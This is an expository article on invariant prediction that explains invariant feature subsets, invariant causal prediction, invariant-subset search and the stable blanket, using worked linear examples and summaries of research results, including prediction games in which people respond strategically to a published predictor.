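# Choosing among invariant feature subsets: worst-case selection, stability-weighted averaging and regret

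## What is an invariant feature subset, and why are there often several?

Invariant prediction is a branch of statistics and machine learning that builds predictors meant to work under conditions other than those of their training data. An ordinary regression uses every feature that correlates with the target. Some of those correlations come from mechanisms that stay the same from one hospital, year or laboratory to the next, but others come from circumstances that change, and a predictor that relies on the latter can fail badly in a new setting. Invariant prediction methods therefore compare data from several sources and restrict the predictor to an invariant subset of features, meaning one whose relation to the target is the same in all of them. Usually more than one subset qualifies. They look equally stable in training but predict differently in a new setting, so a user has to choose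 among them or combine them.

### Environments, risk and causal graphs

An environment is one source of data, such as a hospital or one arm of an experiment, with its own joint distribution of the features and the target Y, the quantity to predict. It is also called a "domain" or "task" in some papers. The risk of a predictor in an environment is its expected loss there. With squared error, the usual choice in this field, the risk is the average of (Y − prediction)² over the environment's distribution.

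A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph, which we assume has no cycles. The direct causes of Y are its parents, the variables that Y directly affects are its children, and its descendants are its children, their children and so on. An intervention replaces a variable's equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. It may fix the variable at a value, or only shift or rescale its noise. Environments differ because different interventions acted on the same model, and an analyst can use these environments without knowing which variables the interventions targeted.

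The graph also determines which variables are informative about each other, through a rule called d-separation. A collider on a path is a variable at which two arrowheads meet, as in rain → wet lawn ← sprinkler. A set S blocks a path if S contains a non-collider on it, or if the path has a collider and S contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S. In the example, rain gives no information about whether the sprinkler ran unless we also know that the lawn, which is the collider, is wet.

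The Markov blanket of Y is the smallest set of features that d-separates Y from all the others. It consists of Y's parents, its children and the other parents of those children. Within a single environment, adding features from outside the blanket doesn't improve the prediction of Y, so a regression on the blanket attains the lowest possible risk there. That regression can predict poorly in a new environment, because the blanket includes Y's children, and a child's equation can change between environments.

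### What invariance requires

A subset S of the features is invariant if the distribution of Y given the features in S is the same in every environment. Some papers use weaker conditions. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the mean of Y given those features stay the same. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) requires, for linear models, that the least-squares coefficients and their risk be the same across environments, which for Gaussian data is equivalent to the full condition.

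The phrase "every environment considered" could mean only the training environments or also the new one. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) distinguish these cases in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. We can use training data to check invariance across the training environments, but we have to assume that it extends to the new environment.

If the equation that generates Y is the same in every environment, the set of Y's parents is invariant, so at least one invariant subset exists. Y is a function of its parents and a noise term that is independent of them. Once the parents' values are fixed, only the noise varies, and its distribution is the same in every environment. Interventions on other variables may change how often the parents take those values, but they cannot change how Y responds. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen,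 2015) states the result for linear models and extends it to nonlinear ones. The result requires that no environment involves an intervention on Y and that no hidden variable influences both Y and its parents. A subset that omits a parent is not guaranteed to be invariant, since the omitted parent may shift and change Y in a way that the remaining features do not account for.

### A worked example

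A small model, adapted from one in Pfister and colleagues, shows how several subsets can qualify at once:

- X1 = noise
- Y = X1 + noise
- X2 = Y + c + noise
- X3 = Y + noise

The four noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant c takes a different value in each environment. X1 is the only parent of Y. X2 and X3 are children of Y, but only the equation for X2 changes between environments.

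We can find the invariant subsets by adding a node E for the environment, with an arrow into every variable whose equation shifts. Peters and colleagues point out that a subset S is invariant when Y is independent of E given the features in S, which d-separation guarantees. Here the only path from E to Y is E → X2 ← Y. X2 is a collider, so the path is blocked unless S includes X2. Four of the eight subsets are therefore invariant: the empty set, {X1}, {X3} and {X1, X3}.

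Their errors differ by a factor of four. Each feature is a noisy reading of Y. X1 equals Y minus one noise term and X3 equals Y plus another, so the error of their average is half the difference between two independent terms and has variance 1/2. Averaging all three features lowers the variance to 1/3 but shifts the prediction by c/3. The table gives each subset's best predictor in an environment with c = 0, and that predictor's mean squared error when the constant is c.

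| Features used | Predictor trained at c = 0 | Mean squared error at shift c | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | yes |
| X1 | X1 | 1 | yes |
| X3 | (2/3)·X3 | 2/3 | yes |
| X1, X3 | (X1 + X3)/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| X2 | (2/3)·X2 | 2/3 + 4c²/9 | no |
| X1, X2 | (X1 + X2)/2 | 1/2 + c²/4 | no |
| X2, X3 | (2/5)·(X2 + X3) | 2/5 + 4c²/25 | no |
| X1, X2, X3 | (X1 + X2 + X3)/3 | 1/3 + c²/9 | no |

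The last row is the regression on the Markov blanket. It has the lowest error in the training environment and keeps its lead over {X1, X3} until |c| passes √1.5, about 1.22. Beyond |c| = 2.45 it does worse than X1 alone, and beyond 3.87 it does worse than ignoring the features and predicting the mean of Y. So invariance has a price when the shift is small, and a user who knew that c would stay below 1.22 would do better with the unstable feature included. For larger shifts {X1, X3} is the best of the eight. (In this model it is also what Pfister and colleagues call the stable blanket, the Markov blanket that remains after removing shifted children of Y and everything downstream of them.)

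The parent set {X1} is invariant, but its error is twice that of {X1, X3}, and even the non-causal subset {X3} predicts Y better than {X1} does. X3 is an effect of Y, so it is a good measure of Y as long as its equation does not change.

### Where the extra subsets come from

In the example, two of the four invariant subsets are invariant only because X1 never shifts. Suppose the environments also move the mean of X1. This adds the path E → X1 → Y to the graph, which only a subset containing X1 can block. The empty set is no longer invariant, because the mean of Y now moves with X1. {X3} is no longer invariant either, because if the mean of X1 moves by d, the trained predictor (2/3)·X3 is off by d/3 on average. {X1} and {X1, X3} remain invariant, but if the equation for X3 also shifts, only {X1} is left.

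More varied environments thus leave fewer invariant subsets. With a single environment, every subset is invariant because there is nothing to compare.

Even when the environments are very diverse, the set of Y's parents may not be the only invariant subset. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that any subset is invariant if it contains all the parents and no descendant of Y, because a non-descendant adds no information about Y once the parents are known. In simulations with eight features and three parents, Patel's test accepted between 92 and 100 percent of the subsets made up of the parents and one non-descendant, but these rates are rough because only eight models were simulated.

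These are the only invariant subsets when the environments disturb (1) every subset that includes a descendant of Y and (2) every subset that lacks a parent. The running example violates the first condition through X3 and the second through the unshifted X1. When both conditions hold, the choice among invariant subsets hardly matters for prediction, because with plentiful data they all yield the same predictor as the parents do. The choice matters when the environments are less diverse.

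A feature further upstream can also replace a parent. Zhang and colleagues analyze a model with four features, here called A, B, C and D. A and C are the parents of Y, B is a cause of C, and D is a child of Y. There are three environments: one with no intervention, one with an intervention on A and one with an intervention on B. Six of the sixteen subsets are invariant, and each contains {A, C} or {A, B}. B can replace C because no environment changed the equation that links them. {A, B} predicts Y less accurately, however, because B does not completely determine C. Its risk exceeds that of {A, C} by the variance of C's noise multiplied by the square of C's effect on Y. An intervention on C would have shown that {A, B} is unstable.

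Coincidence can also make a subset invariant. Peters and colleagues give a case with two parents P and Q, where Y = P + Q + noise and Q = −P + noise, so the direct effect of P on Y cancels its effect through Q. If P and the noise in Q have the same distribution, Y has the same distribution whether nobody intervenes, someone sets P to 0 or someone sets Q to 0. The empty set is then invariant even though the interventions acted on both parents. Many proofs in this field rule out such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those that d-separation implies.

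### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues built invariant causal prediction, a causal discovery method, around this lack of uniqueness. The method applies a statistical test of invariance to every subset of the features. The subsets that pass form the candidate collection, and the method returns their intersection.

Intersecting the accepted subsets guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the result contains only parents of Y, provided each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most α. The parent set is invariant, so it passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it passes, the intersection cannot contain anything outside it. Testing more subsets does not weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee can fail only if the parent set is rejected. Wrongly accepting another subset can only shrink the intersection.

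In the running example, the candidates are the empty set, {X1}, {X3} and {X1, X3}. Their intersection is empty, so an analyst learns nothing about causes. This is correct because no environment disturbed X1. Once X1 shifts as well, the candidates are {X1} and {X1, X3}, and the method returns {X1}, the true parent. At the population level, adding environments can enlarge the intersection but never shrink it. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that the intersection equals the full parent set if, for every feature, some environment includes an intervention on that feature alone that changes its mean or noise variance. They also describe graphs in which a single intervention on a well-placed parent is enough.

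Real data can leave many candidate subsets. Peters and colleagues analysed records of 4,739 American pupils, with 13 attributes each, to find which attributes cause a pupil to obtain a bachelor's degree. They formed two environments by splitting the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles. Of the 8,192 possible subsets, 1,565 passed the test. Only two attributes had effects whose 90 percent confidence intervals excluded zero, the pupil's achievement test score and the indicator that the father had no college degree. The method counts an attribute's effect as zero in any subset that omits it, so both attributes must appear in all 1,565 accepted subsets. The true causes are unknown, so the example is better evidence of how many subsets can pass than of whether the method identified the right attributes.

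Biologists had deleted 1,479 yeast genes one at a time, so the method could be checked against experiments. It proposed eight cause-and-effect pairs that the held-out deletions could test, and six were right. Random guessing would be right about 9 percent of the time. Eight pairs are few, but the result fits the rule's purpose, which is to make a small number of causal claims and rarely be wrong.

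The guarantee depends on the quality of the test. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 features and 1,000 observations, the intersection contained an average of 0.38 false causes per run. False causes can enter the intersection when the test rejects the parent set.

### Why prediction needs a different rule

This kind of caution increases forecast error. In the running example, the intersection is the empty set, whose error of 2 is four times that of {X1, X3}, although both are invariant. After X1 begins to shift, the intersection is {X1}, which still has twice the error of {X1, X3}. The rule discards X3 because some candidates omit it, which is good evidence against calling X3 a cause but no reason to leave it out of a forecast.

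The intersection of the invariant subsets may not itself be invariant. In the four-feature model of Zhang and colleagues, the six invariant subsets have only A in common. A regression on A alone is unstable because interventions on B affect Y through C, and the regression includes neither B nor C. A forecaster who kept only the shared features, assuming they were safe, would therefore get an unstable predictor.

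Rojas-Carulla and colleagues illustrate the difference in purpose with a case where all environments are identical. Every subset is then invariant, so the intersection rule leaves no features to predict from. Their own prediction rule takes the accepted subset with the smallest validation error, which in this case is the full set.

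## How does invariant-subset search choose one set?

The subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tests every subset of the features for invariance, as invariant causal prediction does. It then returns the accepted subset with the lowest prediction error, whereas invariant causal prediction returns the intersection of all accepted subsets. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, call this rule "invariant most-predictive". The search needs labelled data from several training environments but none from the new environment, although a variant can also use labels from the new one.

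### What the method assumes

The method rests on three assumptions about some subset S:

1. The distribution of Y given the features in S is the same in all training environments.
2. It is also the same in the new environment.
3. Y is a linear function of the features in S plus noise. The noise is independent of those features and has the same distribution in every environment.

Training data cannot test the second assumption, which Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call strong. They also doubt that anyone could prove a useful result about an unseen environment without an assumption like it.

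The new environment may contain feature values that never occurred in training, and invariance alone doesn't determine how to extend a fitted curve to them. If the relation is linear, the line fitted in one region also applies in another.

These conditions relax an older assumption called covariate shift, under which the distribution of the features may change but the distribution of Y given all of them may not. Here, only the distribution of Y given the features in S must stay the same. An analyst who knows S can therefore apply any method designed for covariate shift, such as reweighting the training examples to resemble the new environment, to the features in S.

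### The search step by step

The analyst first splits the data into a part for fitting and a part for validation. With p features there are 2^p subsets, and the search does the following for each:

1. Pool the fitting data from all environments and regress Y on the features in the subset.
2. Compute the residuals, the differences between Y and its predicted value, on the validation data.
3. Test whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment.
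4. If the p-value of the test exceeds a threshold δ, keep the subset and record its mean squared error on the validation data.

The search then returns the kept subset with the smallest recorded error. Step 3 works because the residual for a subset that satisfies the first and third assumptions is the noise term plus estimation error, and the noise has the same distribution everywhere.

In the running example with X1, X2 and X3, a test that made no mistakes would keep the four invariant subsets, and the search would return the most accurate of them, {X1, X3}.

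Training error is a sensible way to rank the accepted subsets if all of them stay invariant. Under the linear assumption, the risk of an invariant subset is the variance of its noise term, which is the same in the new environment as in training, so the ranking carries over. The ranking may change if one of the subsets stops being invariant. Suppose the equation for X3 shifts by d for the first time in the new environment. The error of {X1, X3} then rises to 1/2 + d²/4, which is larger than the error of {X1} once |d| passes 1.41.

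Rojas-Carulla and colleagues describe ranking by validation error as a design choice that suits only some applications. A more cautious user could report the predictions of all accepted subsets. If the test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α one of these predictions comes from the subset that satisfies the second assumption. The user could also take the union of the subsets' confidence intervals. The drawback of both options is that they give a range of answers instead of a single one.

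*Learning Transferable Representations* (Rojas-Carulla, 2018) discusses how to split data between fitting and validation. More validation data makes the test more reliable but leaves less for estimating the regression. A linear model has few coefficients to estimate, so most of the data can go to validation. The synthetic experiments used 40 percent for fitting and 60 percent for validation. The right proportion for nonlinear models is an open question that would need careful experiments.

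### Testing the residuals

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer two tests. For Gaussian data, they suggest Levene's test, which checks whether the residuals have the same variance in every environment. They argue that the residual means need no checking because an intercept in the regression makes them zero. But an intercept in a pooled regression only makes the overall mean zero, so the means can still differ between environments.

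In the running example, suppose there are two equally large training environments, with c = −1 and c = 1, and Y is regressed on X2 alone. The pooled slope is 1/2. The residuals have variance 3/4 in both environments, but their means are 1/2 in the first and −1/2 in the second. Levene's test compares only variances, so it would tend to accept {X2}. It would tend to accept the other seven subsets too, because changing c doesn't change any variances. The search would then return the full set, which has a pooled error of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for {X1, X3}. An analyst who expects shifts in means therefore needs a test that also compares means.

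The second test does this by treating the environment label as a random variable and testing whether the residuals are independent of it, which is the case exactly when they have the same distribution in every environment. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which checks whether pairs of observations with similar residuals also tend to come from the same environment. With a suitable measure of similarity, the population value of HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent, so the test can detect differences in mean, variance or shape, given enough data. The p-value is computed from a gamma distribution that approximates the statistic's distribution under independence.

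Both tests assume that the noise is independent of the features. If Y is noisier at high values of some feature, and one environment has more high values than another, the residuals will differ between environments even for the true parents. Patel measured how often tests of this kind reject the true parent set. With a flexible regression the rate was mostly low, but it reached 16 percent for a mechanism that levels off at extreme values, where the spread of the residuals varied with the features. Patel's remedy is to group observations with similar feature values and compare residuals only within each group. For models in which the noise isn't simply added, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest testing directly whether Y is independent of the environment given the features in S.

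### The acceptance level

The threshold δ sets how much evidence of instability a subset can show and still pass. At δ = 0 every subset passes. The full set then normally has the lowest validation error, so the search gives the same result as ordinary regression on the pooled data. As δ rises, fewer subsets pass, and close to 1 none do. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues write that the method then predicts the mean of Y, but in their experiment on δ it returns the subset with the largest p-value. These predictors can be very different, so anyone implementing the method has to choose between them. The other experiments set δ to the conventional 0.05.

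The test can reject a subset that is invariant or accept one that is not, and the second mistake is more serious. At δ = 0.05, it rejects an invariant subset about one time in twenty. If it rejects {X1, X3} in the running example, the search returns {X3} instead, and the prediction error rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Now suppose that c was close to 0 in all training environments, so that the test could not detect the instability of X2. The test would accept the full set, and the search would return it because it has the lowest training error. In a new environment with c = 4, the prediction error would be about 2.1, which is worse than predicting the mean of Y.

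Subsets that the invariance test wrongly accepts are also likely to be chosen, because they contain unstable features, which are often very informative in training. Kühne and colleagues warn more generally that a rule based on a single subset is sensitive to errors in the test, and they recommend averaging over several subsets instead.

### Searching among many features

With 30 features there are more than a billion subsets, too many to test one by one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues propose two shortcuts.

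The first shortcut is to discard most features with the Lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero, and then run the full search on the features that remain. This is safe in principle because, under faithfulness, the smallest invariant subset with the best prediction lies inside the Markov blanket of Y. That subset contains Y's parents, and any other features in it are children of Y or other parents of those children. So if the Lasso keeps the whole Markov blanket, even along with some irrelevant features, the search gives the same answer with unlimited data as a search over all the features. With limited data, the Lasso can miss a relevant feature whose coefficient is small.

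The second shortcut is a greedy search. It starts from the empty set and at each step considers the subsets made by adding or removing one feature. If any of them pass the invariance test, the search moves to the one with the lowest error. If none pass, it moves to the one that comes closest to passing. After a fixed number of steps, it returns the best accepted subset it has seen. The greedy search can handle many more features, but it may not find the subset that a full search would return.

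### The adversarial theorem

Let S be an invariant subset, and let f_S be the predictor that returns the mean of Y given the features in S. The main theoretical result, proved by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, is that no continuous predictor, even one that uses all the features, has a lower worst-case risk than f_S. The worst case is taken over all environments in which Y has the same distribution given the features in S as in training, subject to a technical condition on densities. Everything else may change, including the distribution of the features in S and the relation of the other features to Y.

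The proof is short. Let N be the features outside S.

1. Take any competing predictor f and any distribution Q in the family.
2. Construct a new distribution P from Q. Keep the joint distribution of Y and the features in S, and keep the distribution of the features in N, but make the features in N independent of everything else. In terms of densities, p(x, y) = q(x_S, y) · q(x_N). P belongs to the family, because Y still has the same distribution given the features in S.
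3. Under P, the features in N carry no information about Y. If we fix them at any value, f becomes a function of the features in S alone, and no such function has a lower squared error than the conditional mean f_S. The risk of f under P is therefore at least that of f_S under P.
4. The predictor f_S uses only the features in S, whose joint distribution with Y is the same under P and Q. Its risk is therefore the same under both.

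For any Q, the competitor f has at least as much risk under the corresponding P as f_S has under Q, so the worst-case risk of f is at least as high as that of f_S.

To apply this construction to the running example, let S = {X1, X3} and let the competitor be the average of all three features, which has an error of 1/3 when c = 0. If we replace X2 with an independent variable with the same mean of 0 and variance of 3, the competitor's error triples to 1, while the error of (X1 + X3)/2 stays at 1/2.

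The theorem's worst case allows for more extreme changes than many real environments undergo. In the running example, X2 always tracks Y and only the constant c moves, but the worst case also covers an environment in which X2 is unrelated to Y. A user who knows that changes will be small may prefer the unstable feature, as in the earlier comparison for |c| below 1.22. The guarantee also can't be used to rank invariant subsets, since each one is optimal over its own family of distributions. Kühne and colleagues extend the result to other losses for which the mean is the best prediction, including the log loss for yes-or-no targets.

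### Average error across environments

Most users want to know how the method does on average, because they don't face an opponent. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyze a linear Gaussian model in which Y has several independent causes and one child, Z = γY + noise. Only γ changes between environments. Its value in each environment, including the new one, is drawn independently from a distribution with mean 0 and variance Σ². The invariant predictor uses only the causes, while the pooled predictor is the least-squares regression on all the features. They prove that the invariant predictor's expected error in the new environment is never higher than the pooled predictor's.

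Working out the difference shows where the loss comes from. Let b be the weight that the pooled regression gives to Z, and m the average of γ over the training environments. Let v be the variance of the part of Y that its causes explain, s the variance of Y's noise and t the variance of Z's noise. The invariant predictor has an expected error of s, and the pooled predictor has an expected error of

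s + b² · [(m² + Σ²)·v + Σ²·s + t].

The second term is positive unless b is zero. The average of a few training coefficients is rarely exactly zero, so the regression gives Z some weight. This lowers the training error, but the benefit doesn't carry over to the next environment. Suppose v, s, t and Σ² all equal 1, and two equally large training environments have γ = 1 and γ = 0. The pooled regression gives Z a weight of 2/7. Its training error is 0.86, lower than the invariant predictor's 1, but its expected error in a new environment is 1.27.

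If γ has a nonzero mean, Z is useful on average, and pooling can give a lower expected error than the invariant predictor. For given training coefficients, the invariant predictor has the lower expected error only when Σ² exceeds a threshold that depends on the mean of γ.

The advantage also depends on having few training environments. Pooled regression minimizes the average error over the training environments. If there are a great many, all drawn in the same way as the new one, it also minimizes the expected error in the new environment. The invariant predictor is one of the linear predictors that the regression could have selected, so it cannot do better on average. However, its error is still the same in every environment, while the pooled predictor's error varies with γ.

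A pooled regression can fail even if γ never changes. In a simulation by Rojas-Carulla, Y has one cause and one effect with fixed coefficients, and only the variances of the cause and of the effect's noise differ between environments. On new data from the training distribution, adding the effect to a regression on the cause lowered the logarithm of the mean squared error from −1.6 to −2.94. Across 1,000 new environments, however, the two-feature regression's errors varied widely and were often large, while the cause-only regression's errors stayed close to the variance of Y's noise. The best weight for the effect depends on how noisy it is, so a weight that suits one environment can be badly wrong in another.

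### Synthetic experiments

The main simulation in Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2018) has six features, three that cause Y and three that Y affects. The covariances of the causes change between environments, and so do the coefficients that link Y to its effects. Each training environment has 4,000 observations, and the results are averages over 100 repetitions.

The search had a lower error than pooling for every number of training environments tried. With more than four environments, it recovered an invariant subset. With six, the most tried, it predicted as well as a regression given the true causes, though this finding comes from a single setting. With fewer environments, it did worse than that regression because some unstable subsets still passed the test.

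Pooling also improved as environments were added. Rojas-Carulla suggests that the pooled regression learns to give less weight to features whose relation to Y varies strongly. This fits the argument above that its disadvantage comes from being trained on few environments.

In a larger simulation with 15 causes and 15 other features, only the greedy search was feasible. It beat the other methods tested, several of which did worse than predicting the mean of Y. Two of these transform the features to make their distributions similar across environments. Rojas-Carulla thinks they may have failed because the distributions of the causes themselves differed greatly across environments, and making them similar does not help to predict Y. All these simulations were built to contain a linear invariant subset, so they show how well the search finds such a subset but not how often real data contain one.

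A further experiment tested which features the search leaves out. It again used three causes and three non-causes, but this time none, one, two or all three of the non-causes shifted across the training environments. When none shifted, the search consistently selected all six features. When some shifted, it excluded those in a large share of the 100 repetitions and usually kept the others. Keeping a stable non-cause improves prediction while it remains stable. But the search can only exclude features that shift between training environments, so it will keep one that first shifts after deployment.

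### Yeast genes and school data

For a test on real data, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used the yeast deletion experiments, which measured the activity of 6,170 genes. The data had 160 observational samples, from yeast without a deletion, and 1,479 interventional samples, one per deleted gene. The observational samples formed one training environment, and the interventional samples together formed the other. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from that of the others. For each target gene, the Lasso first picked ten predictor genes, and the search then tried all 1,024 subsets of those ten.

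Each test used a single held-out sample in which one of the ten predictor genes had been deleted. If that gene is a cause of the target, deleting it should change the target too, so the gene remains a good predictor. If it is not a cause, the target stays the same, and a regression that relies on the gene mispredicts it. The deleted gene was a cause in 39 problems. To make the non-causal problems difficult, the researchers chose 269 in which the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target.

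This test is demanding because the search has no data from the one deletion that would most clearly show that a gene is unstable, so it has to infer the instability from the effects of deleting other genes.

Pooling did well on the 39 causal problems and poorly on the 269 non-causal ones. Predicting the mean of the target showed the opposite pattern. The subset search gave reasonable predictions in both groups, and performed about as well as a regression that used the deleted gene only if it was known to be a cause. On the non-causal problems, pooling's squared error exceeded the subset search's by a given factor more often than the reverse, for every factor examined, up to 50.

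These results are good evidence that the search makes fewer severe errors than pooling when a non-causal gene is deleted. They are weaker evidence about average error, because the box plots comparing the methods omit outliers and each test consists of a single observation. The causal group is also small.

The search did no better or worse than pooling on the School data, a standard benchmark of pupils' examination results in which each school is an environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues mention this result without giving figures, and think the schools may not differ enough for invariance to matter. If so, we would expect a tie, because the test would accept nearly every subset and the search would return something close to the full set.

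## What is the stable blanket, and when is it the safest choice?

A user cannot use the adversarial theorem to choose between {X1} and {X1, X3} in the running example, because each subset is evaluated over a different family of environments. The family for {X1} includes an environment in which independent noise with variance 3 replaces X3, but the family for {X1, X3} does not. In that environment, the predictor (X1 + X3)/2 has an error of 2, while X1 alone has an error of 1.

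To rank the subsets, we must first fix a single family of environments. We can get one from a causal graph if the user states which equations may change.

### Constructing the stable blanket

Pfister and colleagues define the stable blanket for a known graph and a known list of shifting equations. The construction has three steps:

1. Find the children of Y whose equations shift.
2. Remove these children and all their descendants.
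3. Take the Markov blanket of Y among the features that remain.

The result consists of Y's parents, its remaining children and the other parents of those children. In the running example, the construction removes only X2, which leaves {X1, X3}.

Step 2 never removes a parent of Y, because in a graph without cycles no descendant of Y can also be its cause. Shifts in a parent don't change the stable blanket either. If X1 starts to shift, the number of invariant subsets falls from four to two, but the stable blanket is still {X1, X3}. But a feature can drop out without shifting. Suppose another feature W also influences X2. W belongs to the Markov blanket, because knowing W makes X2 a better measure of Y. Without X2, W carries no information about Y, so the stable blanket omits it.

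The stable blanket always contains the parents of Y and lies within the Markov blanket. If no child of Y shifts, step 2 removes nothing and the stable blanket equals the Markov blanket. If every child shifts or is downstream of one that does, only the parents remain.

To see why the stable blanket is invariant, take any path from the environment node E to Y and look at the last feature before Y. There are three cases:

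- The feature is a parent of Y. It is a non-collider in the blanket, so it blocks the path.
- The feature is a removed child, or a child downstream of one. The path leaves E in one direction and Y in the other, so it must contain a collider. The collider nearest to Y is this child or one of its descendants. Step 2 removed all of these, so the collider blocks the path.
- The feature is a remaining child. If it is a non-collider, it blocks the path itself. If it is a collider, the feature before it on the path is another parent of that child, which is also in the blanket and blocks the path.

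### The lowest error among invariant subsets

Pfister and colleagues prove that no invariant subset has a lower mean squared error, averaged over the environments, than the stable blanket. They assume that the graph has no cycles or hidden variables and that the environments leave the equation for Y unchanged.

An invariant subset cannot contain a shifted child or anything downstream of one, because including such a feature opens the path E → child ← Y, and under faithfulness the distribution of Y given the subset then changes between environments. Among the remaining features, those outside the stable blanket add no information about Y once we know the blanket.

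Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the lowest risk in every environment among all predictors that ignore the removed features. This is stronger than having the lowest average risk, since an average can hide a bad result in one environment. The other predictors can be any functions of the remaining features, and the result holds for any loss for which the mean is the best prediction. The stable blanket is therefore at least as accurate as the parents in every environment.

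### Least squares under strong shifts

Pfister and colleagues show that, in a linear model whose interventions each act on one variable, ordinary least squares fitted to the pooled data can exclude unstable features without any test of invariance, but only in the limit. The weights on all features outside the stable blanket go to zero as the variance of the interventions across environments goes to infinity. More data of the same kind do not help, because the limit is in the strength of the shifts, not the sample size.

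The running example shows how slowly this happens. Suppose there are two equally large training environments, with c = −τ and c = τ. The pooled regression on all three features then gives X2 a weight of 1/(3 + 2τ²). In a new environment with shift c, this regression has a lower error than {X1, X3} when c² is below 1.5 + 2τ². The error of {X1, X3} is 0.5 in every row of this table.

| Training shifts | Weight on X2 | Pooled regression is better up to | Pooled error at c = 20 |
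|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | \|c\| = 1.22 | 44.8 |
| ±1 | 0.200 | \|c\| = 1.87 | 16.4 |
| ±3 | 0.048 | \|c\| = 4.42 | 1.36 |
| ±10 | 0.005 | \|c\| = 14.2 | 0.505 |

For large τ, the pooled regression is the better choice until the new shift is about 1.4 times as large as the training shifts. It is therefore reasonable when the training environments are at least as extreme as the new one. The stable blanket is useful when a user expects shifts larger than any in the training data.

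### When people respond to the predictor

Shifts may be particularly large when someone has a reason to cause them. Kühne and colleagues study a game between a leader, who publishes a predictor, and a follower, who sees it and then intervenes on some of the features. In their example, a car insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Installing safety features lowers both the premium and the risk of a claim, but choosing another colour may lower the premium without changing the risk.

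In one real case, American credit scoring models have traditionally counted credit cards on which an applicant is only an authorized user. Companies began selling applicants a place on a stranger's well-kept account, which raised the applicants' scores but did not make them more likely to repay. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28 percent of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. It later decided to give them less weight instead, after warnings that ignoring them might break a rule protecting spouses who share an account. Ignoring the accounts has no detectable effect on overall accuracy, but it makes scores less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

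In the formal game, the leader knows which features the follower can change but may not know what the follower wants. Each possible intervention produces an environment. Given the leader's predictor f, the follower picks the environment that best serves their own objective, and the leader wants an f with low risk in that environment. If several environments suit the follower equally well, the leader evaluates f by its risk in the worst of them.

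Followers may also use information that played no part in the training data, for instance by setting one feature according to the value of another, which adds arrows to the graph. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket stays the same as long as the new arrows create no cycle and do not start from Y or from any feature that step 2 removes. A leader can therefore find the stable blanket from the training graph. The condition is realistic for an applicant who edits a form before submitting it, but less realistic for someone who changes one feature, watches the effect and then changes another.

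### Comparing the stable blanket with the parents

Earlier work on such games often restricts the predictor to the parents of Y. A follower can then change the prediction only by changing a cause of Y, which may improve the real outcome. The stable blanket offers similar protection with a lower error. Kühne and colleagues prove that the leader's risk with the stable blanket is never higher than with the parents for two kinds of follower:

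- an adversary who maximizes the leader's risk
- a follower who wants to raise (or lower) the average prediction, minus a cost that doesn't depend on the predictor

The first case follows because a predictor with a lower risk in every environment also has a lower maximum risk. In the second case, the average prediction from any invariant subset equals the true average of Y in every environment. The follower therefore gets the same benefit from each intervention under both predictors and makes the same choice. In the resulting environment, the stable blanket is at least as accurate as the other predictor.

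This also means that people can raise the average prediction from an invariant subset only by raising the average of Y.

With other objectives, the parents can be the better choice. Kühne and colleagues give an example with a yes-or-no target Y, where the follower sets Y's only parent to 0 or 1. The probability that Y = 1 is 1/2 if the parent is 0 and 1/3 if it is 1. A child of Y reveals Y when the parent is 1 and is uninformative when the parent is 0. The stable blanket contains both features, so its squared error is 1/4 when the parent is 0 and zero when it is 1. The parent alone gives errors of 1/4 and 2/9.

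Now suppose the follower wants the average *squared* prediction to be as small as possible. Against the parent-based predictor, the follower chooses 1, and the leader's error is 2/9. Against the stable blanket, choosing 1 would give perfect predictions of 0 and 1, whose average square is 1/3. Choosing 0 gives an average square of 1/4, so the follower chooses 0, and the leader's error is 1/4. The follower responds to the better predictor by choosing the environment where prediction is hardest. This objective is unusual, but the example shows that lower risk in every environment does not guarantee a better result in the game.

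### Worst-case risk among all predictors

The competing predictors so far have not used the removed features, but a leader might do better by giving a shifted child some weight. Whatever the follower's goal, the leader's risk in the game is at most the worst-case risk over all environments the follower could produce. Kühne and colleagues therefore ask when the stable blanket minimizes this worst-case risk among all predictors.

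They prove that it does if the follower's options include sufficiently strong interventions. For every environment e there must be a second environment e′ with two properties. The features in the stable blanket have the same distribution in e′ as in e, and the removed features add no information about Y beyond what the remaining ones contain. The proof takes three steps:

1. In e′ the removed features are useless, so no predictor has a lower risk there than the stable blanket.
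2. The stable blanket has the same risk in e and e′, because its features and Y have the same joint distribution in both.
3. The worst-case risk of any competitor is therefore at least the risk of the stable blanket in e. This is true for every e, including the one where the stable blanket does worst.

Two simpler conditions together guarantee that e′ exists. The follower must be able to replace all the shifted children with independent noise without changing the other equations, and no unshifted child of Y may be downstream of a shifted one. Both conditions are plausible if, for example, Y is a health outcome and its children are separate questionnaires that patients fill in themselves.

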